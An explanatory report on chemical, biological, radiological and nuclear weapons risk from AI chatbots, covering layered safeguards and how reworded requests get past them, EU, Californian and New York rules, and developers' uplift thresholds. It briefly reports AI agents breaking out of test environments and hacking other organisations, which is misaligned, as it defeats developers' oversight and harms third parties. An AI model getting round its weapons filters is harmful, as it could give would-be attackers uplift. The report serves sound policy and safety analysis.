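# Chemical and nuclear weapons risk from AI chatbots, and why safety filters can fail when a request is reworded

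## What these weapons require and how chatbots are meant to refuse

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions on almost any subject, including advanced chemistry, biology and physics. Governments and AI developers worry that this could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon capable of killing many people. Developers train their chatbots to refuse to help with such weapons, and several of the largest companies run further checks around the chatbot in case it fails to refuse. How much protection this gives depends on what a would-be attacker lacks and on whether the chatbot still refuses when the request is reworded.

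### The four kinds of weapon

A chemical weapon harms people through a chemical's toxic effects on the body. A biological weapon uses living organisms, or toxins that organisms produce, to cause disease or death. A radiological weapon exposes people to radiation or contaminates a place with radioactive material, without a nuclear explosion. A nuclear weapon gets its energy from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei, and destroys by blast, heat and radiation. These definitions roughly follow *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights. The study covers only attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. Some such limit is useful because "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) otherwise covers everything from a poisoning with a handful of victims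 to the destruction of a city.

The law defines a chemical weapon largely by its purpose. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty that bans them. Under the definition in OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, every toxic chemical or precursor (an ingredient for making one) is a chemical weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose and in a quantity that fits that purpose. Munitions and equipment designed to release toxic chemicals also count, even when their owner stores the parts separately. Some of the chemicals involved have ordinary industrial uses. This makes filtering a chatbot harder, because the treaty's definition depends on a person's intentions and the filter has only the words of the conversation.

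### What stands in the way

Building a weapon takes more than information. According to VCDNP (2026), a non-proliferation centre in Vienna, nuclear, biological and chemical weapons have traditionally depended on physical materials and equipment, specialised facilities and human expertise. These cost money, and the builder has to keep the work hidden throughout. Gupta and colleagues therefore included in their scoring expert estimates of how likely security forces were to stop the plot in each phase. *Non-State actors' pursuit of CBRN weapons* (2016), a paper in the International Review of the Red Cross, treats technical barriers as the gap between what is possible in theory and what armed groups manage in practice.

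Part of the expertise is in textbooks. The rest is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia, describes it as what someone can do at a laboratory bench, including the many small corrections that nobody writes down. Because of this, a protocol can work for one person and fail for another who follows the same steps.

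The main barrier differs by weapon, and for nuclear weapons it is the material. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium of a kind that states produce in a few large facilities and guard closely, and information alone cannot supply it. West Point's Combating Terrorism Center judged that even illicit suppliers motivated by profit were unlikely to obtain this material, though it expected them to be of some help with simple chemical and biological weapons. The scenarios of Gupta and colleagues reflect the same difference. Their chemical and biological plans covered production, weaponisation and deployment, while the nuclear plan had no manufacturing step and consisted of acquiring the material, transporting it and taking it across a border.

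Radiological weapons also need radioactive material, but the material doesn't have to be capable of fueling a nuclear explosion, so it is less scarce. The difficulty is obtaining it unnoticed and handling it without injury.

The hard part of making a chemical weapon comes after obtaining the ingredients. Many ingredients have lawful uses, although the Chemical Weapons Convention lists certain precursors for international verification. Making a toxic agent in quantity is dangerous and difficult, and so is delivering it in a way that harms many people. Nicolò Miotto, writing for the European Leadership Network, calls weaponisation a main obstacle for terrorist groups because it required specialised knowledge that people outside the field rarely have.

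Knowledge matters most for biological weapons. In a podcast from George Mason University's Schar School (2024), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that policymakers overestimate how easily rogue governments and terrorists could acquire these weapons because they assume the main obstacle is scarce material, as it is for nuclear weapons. The main obstacle in biology is know-how, and even a thorough grasp of civilian work with the same organisms does not transfer easily to weapons work.

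A chatbot can supply information, including some of what was once considered tacit knowledge, but not materials such as plutonium. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which o3, an OpenAI model, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Troubleshooting in writing is easier than doing the work, and the report stresses that the effect on real risk remains uncertain while novices still face obstacles such as equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures. It also reports disagreement over whether chatbots most help people with no background or people with expertise, who would work faster.

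In OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an advisory group to the organisation warned that AI tools could lower the expertise and time needed to design or modify toxic chemicals. The group was particularly interested in automated laboratories, which carry out experiments with little human handling and sometimes by remote control. These laboratories are still mostly used in advanced research, but if they spread, the need for tacit skill will be less of a barrier than it is now.

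### What happens to a harmful request

A chatbot consists of a model and the software around it. ChatGPT, for instance, is a product that OpenAI built by adding a chat window, web access, content filters and other parts to models such as GPT-5. The model is a neural network, a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and other data instead of following hand-written rules. Further training turns it into a useful assistant. Because the training text comes from across the internet, it includes a great deal of science. Developers can remove dangerous material before training, but Bengio and colleagues note that this seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, and removing a broad field also takes it away from students and legitimate researchers.

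OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the fullest public account of what happens when someone asks a chatbot for help making a chemical weapon. OpenAI published this safety document in July 2026 with a family of three models. Other companies' systems differ in detail, but the main stages the card describes are typical.

The first safeguard is refusal training, which takes place long before a user sends a request. The developer trains the model itself to decline harmful requests, using examples of such requests and of acceptable responses. OpenAI takes its examples from both real conversations and artificial ones based on threat scenarios. The model learns a tendency to refuse rather than a fixed rule, so rewording a request can affect whether it refuses.

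Chatbot developers also use classifiers, which are separate models that read a request or an answer and block it if it looks dangerous. OpenAI uses a fast classifier to scan the messages in every conversation for two topics, one covering biology and chemistry and the other cybersecurity. This monitor is not designed to catch questions about nuclear weapons, which fall outside both topics. If the topic matches, a slower and more capable model examines the chatbot's answer, decides which category of threat it belongs to, if any, and blocks it if the category is high-risk. For ordinary users, this second check also blocks some laboratory help that has peaceful uses, but vetted research organisations can apply for wider access.

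The two larger GPT-5.6 models have an additional check that monitors their internal activations, the numbers that pass through the network, while they write an answer. When the pattern of these numbers suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer on the user's screen while a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue.

The last stage monitors accounts for patterns across conversations that no single exchange would reveal, such as repeated attempts to get usable instructions. An account that crosses a risk threshold goes to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. OpenAI may then watch the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, restrict its access to advanced biology, or suspend or ban it. For a later model, described in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI also trained a more cautious version of the refusal behaviour,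 which it can switch on in high-risk situations.

A single-layer filter relies on only one of these checks, most commonly refusal training. In that case, no classifier screens the request or the answer, and nothing flags repeated attempts by the same user, so any answer the model gives reaches the user. Open-weight models normally work this way because anyone can download their trained parameters and run them on their own machines, where the developer's outer checks don't apply. Bengio and colleagues point out that users can also remove the refusal training.

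Many safety tests run on a model without the classifiers that protect it in public use. OpenAI says its tests of attempts to get past Astra's refusals measure only one layer of protection because they leave out these classifiers. A bad result in such a test shows a weakness in the model, but not necessarily in the product. Using several checks in sequence helps only if they fail on different requests, so OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers.

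### Unsafe answers and uplift

The most common measure of a filter is the unsafe-answer rate, which research papers often call the attack success rate. Testers send a set of harmful requests, a judge (a person or another model) marks each answer as safe or unsafe, and the rate is the share of requests that got unsafe answers. On OpenAI's severe biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of its family, responded safely 94.3% of the time, an unsafe-answer rate of 5.7%. Astra's rate was 0.2%. Both figures are for the model alone. A model could reach zero by refusing everything, so OpenAI also measures needless refusals of harmless biology questions, which rose from 1.1% to 2.2%.

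The concern about chatbots and these weapons is uplift, which is how much an AI model increases a person's ability to cause harm beyond what they could do with search engines and books. Gupta and colleagues measured it against a comparison group that had internet access through a traditional search engine. If 10 in 100 novices could complete a step with a search engine, and 12 in 100 could when they also had a chatbot, the uplift would be two in 100, however alarming the chatbot's answers looked. The result depends heavily on who counts as a novice, which broadly means a person with little or no training in the relevant science. Gupta and colleagues required at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject for their chemical scenarios, but set no minimum for the nuclear ones. AI companies have set their own thresholds for how much uplift should worry them.

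An unsafe answer may fail to provide uplift because it is wrong. Chatbots still give confident, incorrect answers at significant rates, and Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful replies to 19% of medical questions. A judge who marks an answer as unsafe has usually established only that the model complied with the request, not that the answer would work, and laws and treaties limit how far researchers can test this. The answer may also be correct but cover only one of many steps, leaving the person stuck at the next. Or it may repeat what an encyclopedia already offers, adding little beyond convenience.

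OpenAI relies on the second of these points in the Astra card. It writes that it worries less about a single answer getting past one layer, because an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, and refusals, blocks and bans would keep interrupting the work. The company calls this a hypothesis. It is plausible given the barriers above, but it assumes that later checks exist and detect the repeated requests, so it gives little reassurance about a model with a single-layer filter.

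The unsafe-answer rate can also mislead in the other direction. It gives every unsafe answer the same weight, so a fact from a school textbook counts as much as the one correction that makes a failed procedure work. It also covers only the requests that the testers thought to write, in the words they chose.

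## The laws that single out these weapons: the EU code, California and New York

Until recently, AI developers decided for themselves whether to test for CBRN risk and what to do about the results. The European Union and California now require the largest developers to assess this risk and explain how they manage it, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. Under these laws, each developer must set its own limits, document them and keep to them. None of the laws sets a maximum unsafe-answer rate or lists the questions a chatbot must refuse.

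### What the EU expects of a developer

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which roughly means that the models are among the most capable and could cause large-scale harm across the EU. *Recital 110*, part of the Act's preamble, includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, particularly the ways AI could lower the barriers to developing or using a weapon. It says international efforts had already identified this concern.

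The details are in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to show they are meeting the Act's requirements, although following it is not conclusive proof. Other companies have to show compliance in another way. Most of the relevant companies have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

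Companies must always assess four risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University: CBRN, loss of human control over a model, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The CBRN category covers accidents as well as attacks. It includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors and significantly increasing the harm they could do. A model could therefore fall under it by helping a novice get started or by helping a trained chemist cause more deaths.

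For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen and then gathers evidence, including tests of the model. The Code's examples of tests include question sets, attempts to break the safeguards, human uplift studies, and proxy evaluations, which stand in for tests that would need classified material. Testers must try at least as hard as a real attacker would to get dangerous help out of the model. They also need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because they learn little about a model's knowledge when it refuses to answer. Qualified outsiders must run tests too, unless the company has looked for them and found none, or the model is no riskier than one that has already gone through the process.

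The company next estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the model with a set of risk tiers. It chooses these tiers itself, much as companies already choose their own uplift thresholds. For CBRN, however, the tiers must be measurable, be based on what the model can do, and include at least one that the model has not reached. The company also has to leave a safety margin, partly because people may get around the safeguards. If the risk is still unacceptable, the company can't proceed until the risk is reduced, which may mean delaying, restricting or withdrawing the model.

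Under the Code, safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking, which means getting a model to answer requests it should refuse, including by rewording them. The Code suggests refusal training and filters as safeguards, but a company can't rely on them just because they stop plainly worded requests. It has to test whether people can get around them. The Code sets no number for "sufficiently", so the company first judges whether its safeguards meet the standard, and the regulator can challenge that judgement. Whether they are sufficient also depends on how the company releases the model. Refusal training that is adequate behind several other checks may be inadequate in an open-weight model, where users can remove it.

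Before release, the company sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain why the risk is acceptable and what would make it unacceptable, compare the risk with and without safeguards, and describe the safeguards' limitations. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Officials can use these samples to assess the model's answers for themselves, since the test result, like any unsafe-answer rate, depends on the questions and on the judge.

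### Enforcement in late 2026

Companies had a year to comply before the Commission could enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, get access to a model for testing and order a company to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). In serious cases, it can ask a company to restrict or recall a model. The European Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and keeps the formal powers for cases where these are not enough.

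The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under the Act.

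The first formal investigations may follow soon, but they will probably concern hacking. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. Over the summer, AI agents at the two companies had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. The outcome could still matter for CBRN, since companies also do much of their work on dangerous capabilities before release, but it would not settle how robust a CBRN filter has to be.

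The AI Office also has few people to check what companies send it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* With so few staff, the AI Office will have to rely heavily on the companies' own tests.

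### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls SB 53 the first law of its kind in the United States. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as broadly trained, general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

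The law's central term is "catastrophic risk". AGORA's text of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model providing "expert-level assistance in the creation or release of" a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

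CBRN is thus the only part of California's definition that concerns a model helping a person do harm. If someone directs a chatbot at every step of a cyberattack, the oversight clause does not cover the attack, however much damage it does. CBRN stands out more in California's law than in the EU Code, which also requires companies to assess human misuse of AI for hacking and manipulation.

The law does not define "expert-level", but it excludes information that is already public in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion is close to the idea of uplift. It is easy to apply to a fact copied from a textbook, but harder to apply when a chatbot gathers scattered facts, puts them in order and corrects a user's mistakes. Each fact may be public even though the combined help is not, so a developer could argue either that the exclusion applies or that it does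 not.

Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, reduce the risk and use outside assessors. They must follow it and review it every year. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. They may remove information to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith.

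SB 53 does not require a minimum level of protection, so a company could meet this part of the law by publishing a weak framework and following it. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. For CBRN misuse, an incident counts only if harm has already occurred. If a researcher finds that a reworded request gets a dangerous answer but nobody acts on the answer, the developer does not have to report it as an incident.

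The computing threshold leaves another gap. Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and better training methods could produce a dangerous model below the threshold. In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may pose a catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be necessary. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

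### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The changes brought it much closer to California's law, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The act's definition of catastrophic risk, in the text on the New York State Senate website, opens with the same words as California's.

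As in California, large developers in New York will have to publish and follow a framework that sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and applies safeguards. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" these matters, while Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, so New York's law could require more than a statement of general principles. An office within New York's Department of Financial Services will also be able to write further rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office could use them to make the requirements more specific without new legislation.

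### The federal position in the United States

Federal policy has moved from compulsory reporting towards voluntary testing. In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. The models his order described as dangerous included any that could make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use CBRN weapons. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

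In June 2025, the Department of Commerce turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and assigned it to test models for national security risks, with an emphasis on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the next month, also called for CAISI to work on CBRN risks with agencies that have relevant expertise. CAISI relies on voluntary agreements with developers. Its mandate does not include the power to compel a company to submit a model or to stop a release, both of which the EU can do in some form.

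Trump has also tried to limit state AI laws. On 11 December 2025, he signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge those that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law. That would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. Hochul signed the RAISE Act after the order, and in March 2026 Cooley still described a system led by the states in the absence of federal legislation. SB 53 lets developers follow a federal standard for incident reporting instead of the state's if California recognises it as equivalent or stricter.

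### Why these weapons get priority

The European Commission's Code lists several features that contribute to a systemic risk, and two of them fit CBRN weapons particularly well. The harm is difficult or impossible to reverse, and a few people can cause a disproportionate amount of it. A contagious disease is the clearest example, because it can keep spreading after the attackers have stopped. A nuclear explosion also fits. Chemical and radiological weapons fit less well because their effects are usually more local, although contamination can last a long time.

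The argument for regulating chatbots depends on whether they make the harm more likely, as well as on how large the harm could be. Biological weapons are the strongest case, since the potential harm is very large and the main barrier is know-how. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues has a section on biological and chemical risks but none on nuclear or radiological ones. The laws' four-part label, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, is therefore broader than the concern about biological weapons that best supports it.

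Bengio and colleagues also report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Such results don't show that the models would help, but governments that wait for evidence that they would may get it only from an attack. The EU's Code follows this reasoning and applies the precautionary principle to risks that the available data can't yet fully assess.

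Governments had also agreed to restrict these weapons long before chatbots existed. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires its members to criminalise the banned activities. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975, but it has no inspection body like the OPCW. The more limited Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-armed states and commits them to negotiate towards disarmament, while its other members agree not to acquire nuclear weapons.

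These treaties deal mainly with governments. United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other non-state actors to make, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also control the materials involved. The resolution does not expressly cover radiological weapons, but a separate convention on nuclear terrorism does.

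This history makes CBRN easier to regulate than many other kinds of misuse. Security professionals need to know how cyberattacks work to stop them, and persuasion is part of ordinary politics, but no private citizen has a lawful reason to build a nuclear weapon. That alone doesn't show that chatbots need special rules. One could argue that a chatbot's instructions matter less if states already control the dangerous materials, which is persuasive for nuclear weapons but much less so for biological ones.

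Secrecy is a more practical reason for governments to be involved. States with nuclear weapons classify much of what they know about designing them, so a developer's staff may be unable to tell whether a model's answer is correct, and officials can't just give them the right one. By contrast, almost anyone can recognise a fraudulent email. This is why CAISI's links with other agencies matter, and why the Code allows proxy tests for classified material. Secrecy explains why companies need government help with testing, but not why CBRN should rank above other risks. It also matters less in biology, where much of the relevant science is public.

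### The objection from commoner harms

Regulators have limited time, so time spent on attacks that may never happen leaves less for harms that people already suffer. Bengio and colleagues describe the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images as well documented, although data on how often it happens are limited. In 2026 they narrowed their report to risks at the frontier of AI, dropping the previous edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The EU's Code similarly requires companies to always assess CBRN risks, but lists discrimination, privacy and child sexual abuse material only as examples to draw on when they look for further risks.

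Supporters of this priority can reply that other laws deal with these harms. Most state AI laws and proposals in the United States focus on issues such as bias and discrimination, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act are exceptions. In the EU, the AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, and other legislation covers privacy and illegal content. The omissions from Bengio and colleagues' report were also deliberate, because a separate United Nations scientific panel on AI considers broader concerns.

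This reply depends on the other laws, and some of them face delay or political opposition. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Lawfare notes that the delay does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, so the rules that cover CBRN kept to their timetable while rules aimed at more everyday harms risked being postponed. In the United States, Trump's order criticised Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination by name.

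The two kinds of harm call for different timing. When chatbots contribute to fraud or discrimination, regulators can count complaints, investigate cases and tighten the rules. This is slow and leaves victims, but what regulators learn from each case can help prevent the next. With a biological attack, the first case could be catastrophic. That justifies requiring CBRN tests before a model's release, even while the evidence is uncertain, but not postponing the rules on more common harms, which need their own staff and enforcement.

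## How developers define meaningful uplift

The EU, California and New York all let each company decide how much help with a weapon is too much. Several companies had done so before any of these laws took effect. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the published safety policies of twelve developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Each policy promises stronger safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it could contribute to severe harm.

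### Where five companies draw the line

The table lists the lowest weapons threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and in the frameworks that Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon published in 2025.

| Company and date of policy | Who gets the help | What the help lets them do | Compared with | Weapons covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
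| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and deploy, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Not stated | Chemical and biological |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 | Chemical and biological |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional harm on a severe scale | The harm expected without the model | All four |
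| Meta, February 2025 | People with low or moderate skill | Acquire known weapons of medium impact | What they could do without the model | Chemical and biological |
| Amazon, February 2025 | People who are not experts in the subject | Reliably produce and deploy a weapon | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | All four |

The choice of baseline affects how soon a model reaches a developer's threshold for meaningful uplift. OpenAI's baseline is 2021, before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so everything that chatbots have added since then counts as uplift. Amazon compares a model with existing public tools, which keep improving. If free AI tools already give a novice most of what a new model offers, the new model adds little by Amazon's measure, even if the novice can do far more than in 2021.

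Amazon also sets a higher bar by requiring that the non-expert can succeed reliably. A model could give a non-expert significant help, in Anthropic's sense, even if most of their attempts still failed. Gupta and colleagues, several of whom work at Amazon, say that company frameworks largely require reliable production, but neither Anthropic's threshold nor OpenAI's mentions it.

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a higher threshold for help to people who already have skills. Anthropic's covers novel chemical and biological weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model to design and deploy such a weapon without recruiting the world-leading specialist it would otherwise need, one of perhaps a few hundred people. For this threshold, Anthropic does state a baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's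 higher threshold, "Critical", applies to a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can run the whole production process through laboratory equipment without a human.

The companies respond differently when a model crosses a threshold. At its lower threshold, Anthropic commits to keeping its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include classifiers, controls on which users are exempt from the classifiers, rewards for people who find weaknesses, and security against theft of the model. For novel weapons, it would extend the protections to a wider range of uses and recommend ways for policymakers to detect such threats early. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it deploys a model at its lower level, "High", and also during development at its higher level, "Critical".

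Google DeepMind reviews whether its safeguards are adequate before it widely releases a model that has reached its threshold. Amazon commits not to deploy such a model without adequate safeguards. Under Meta's framework, the company could not release a model that gave significant uplift until it had reduced the risk, and it had to stop developing any model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack.

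### The move away from nuclear and radiological weapons

Anthropic and OpenAI both used to track chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic still had CBRN thresholds in the spring of 2025. OpenAI included nuclear and radiological threats in the first, trial version of its framework, but moved them to a research category in April 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, this category is for risks that researchers understand poorly or can't yet test well.

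The laws name all four kinds of weapon, so the companies have written further documents to comply with them. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework that covers nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code. OpenAI still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

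Leaving out nuclear weapons is easy to defend, because a chatbot can't supply plutonium. Leaving out radiological weapons is harder to defend, because Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for these weapons in their trial.

### How much a tripling matters

None of the five companies attaches a number to words such as "significant" or "material" in these thresholds. A hypothetical example shows how much the meaning of these words matters. Suppose 100 people a year try to build a biological weapon, and 1% succeed using search engines and books. The expected number of successes is one a year. If a chatbot raises the success rate to 3%, the expected number rises to three.

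Relative uplift is the ratio of the two rates, here a factor of three. Absolute uplift is the difference between them, here two percentage points, or two more successful attacks a year.

If the task is so hard that only 0.001% of novices succeed without the chatbot and 0.003% succeed with it, the relative uplift is still a factor of three, but the expected number of successes rises only from 0.001 to 0.003 a year. The average wait for a success would fall from 1,000 years to about 333.

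The number of people who try matters as much as the success rate. If the chatbot also makes the project look more achievable, so that 200 people try instead of 100, a 3% success rate gives six expected successes a year. A trial that recruits volunteers and gives them a task can estimate the change in the success rate, but not how many more people would try.

Safeguards can reduce this increase. Suppose filters keep 90 of the original 100 people from getting any useful help. Those 90 still succeed at the old rate of 1% and the other ten succeed at 3%, which gives 0.9 + 0.3, or 1.2 successes a year, so the filters have prevented most of the increase. This assumes that the ten are typical. If the people who get past a filter are also the most persistent and skilled, they probably had better odds to begin with, and the filter prevents less than this calculation suggests.

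A small absolute uplift can still matter if the weapon is destructive enough. In the hard case above, the chatbot adds 0.002 successes a year. If each success killed a million people, that would add 2,000 expected deaths a year. By comparison, two more attacks a year that killed 100 people each would add 200 deaths. This is a reason for Anthropic to have a separate threshold for weapons on the scale of COVID-19, even though very few teams could build one with or without a chatbot.

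### Acting before there is proof

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It had judged an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below the threshold not to need them. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* explains that Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was above the threshold, though it had not established that it was. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 kept the lighter protections.

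OpenAI took the same step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out computer tasks. It treated the system as High for biology and chemistry, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Weeks later, Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had reached an early-warning level below its CBRN threshold.

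Anthropic's own rules had made such a decision likely. In October 2024, the company stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and began to require a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. If the evidence is too ambiguous to make that case, the company has to add the safeguards.

The precautionary approach makes sense because unnecessary safeguards cost money and block some legitimate laboratory questions, while missing safeguards could contribute to an attack. But a rating reached this way means only that the company could not rule out the ability, and people may take it to mean that the company found it.

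### Ratings in late 2026

Anthropic calls its threshold for known weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel weapons CB-2. Its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) places the model above CB-1 and below CB-2. In the summary, Anthropic judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but in the detailed findings it says this is hard to establish with full confidence and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having them.

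The evidence for CB-1 is stronger than a purely precautionary decision would require. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test that includes images, while the experts who took it averaged 0.221. On both longer virology tasks, it also exceeded 0.80, the score Anthropic considers notable. Like other written tests, these provide little evidence about laboratory work.

For CB-2, Anthropic relied mostly on the opinions of experts who worked with the model. They rated its help from 0, for nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple searches, to 4, for rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. With so few chemists and such different ratings, the chemical result depends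 heavily on whom the company asked.

Anthropic also tested whether the model could make up for missing expertise. It asked teams of biologists and AI specialists to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Some teams included a specialist in plant disease, while others had only general microbiologists. Teams with a specialist scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups apart, and seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. This looks close to what CB-2 describes, but Anthropic placed the model below the threshold because of its weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and errors that only an expert would catch.

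Anthropic admitted some uncertainty about this conclusion. Uncertainty had been enough to trigger the ASL-3 protections for Opus 4, but this time Anthropic kept the model below CB-2. It still restricted the model's help with advanced biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses, as it had for the previous Mythos model, so some of the extra protection that CB-2 calls for was in place without the rating.

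The newest version came out on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two names refer to one underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong biology safeguards, while vetted organisations can apply to use Mythos, which has looser ones. Anthropic again decided that the model did not reach CB-2.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes some of the supporting results from the new system card. In one exercise, graders estimated that participants would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. However, Mowshowitz notes that no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

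OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra both have the kind of biology safeguards that a High rating requires. In cybersecurity, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High and has since announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, the next level up.

### Vague thresholds and self-assessment

Critics say the thresholds are too vague to show when a model has crossed one. According to the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, it is unclear whether OpenAI's High level means enabling 0.01% of novices to create a weapon or 100% of them. If 100 people tried each year, as in the invented example, 0.01% would mean one success a century and 100% would mean 100 a year.

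Anthropic's decisions have drawn similar criticism. Mowshowitz describes the close calls as "a function of vibes" and says the company gathers a lot of data, sees that the numbers have gone up a little, and then decides. Mowshowitz asks what higher number would have triggered CB-2.

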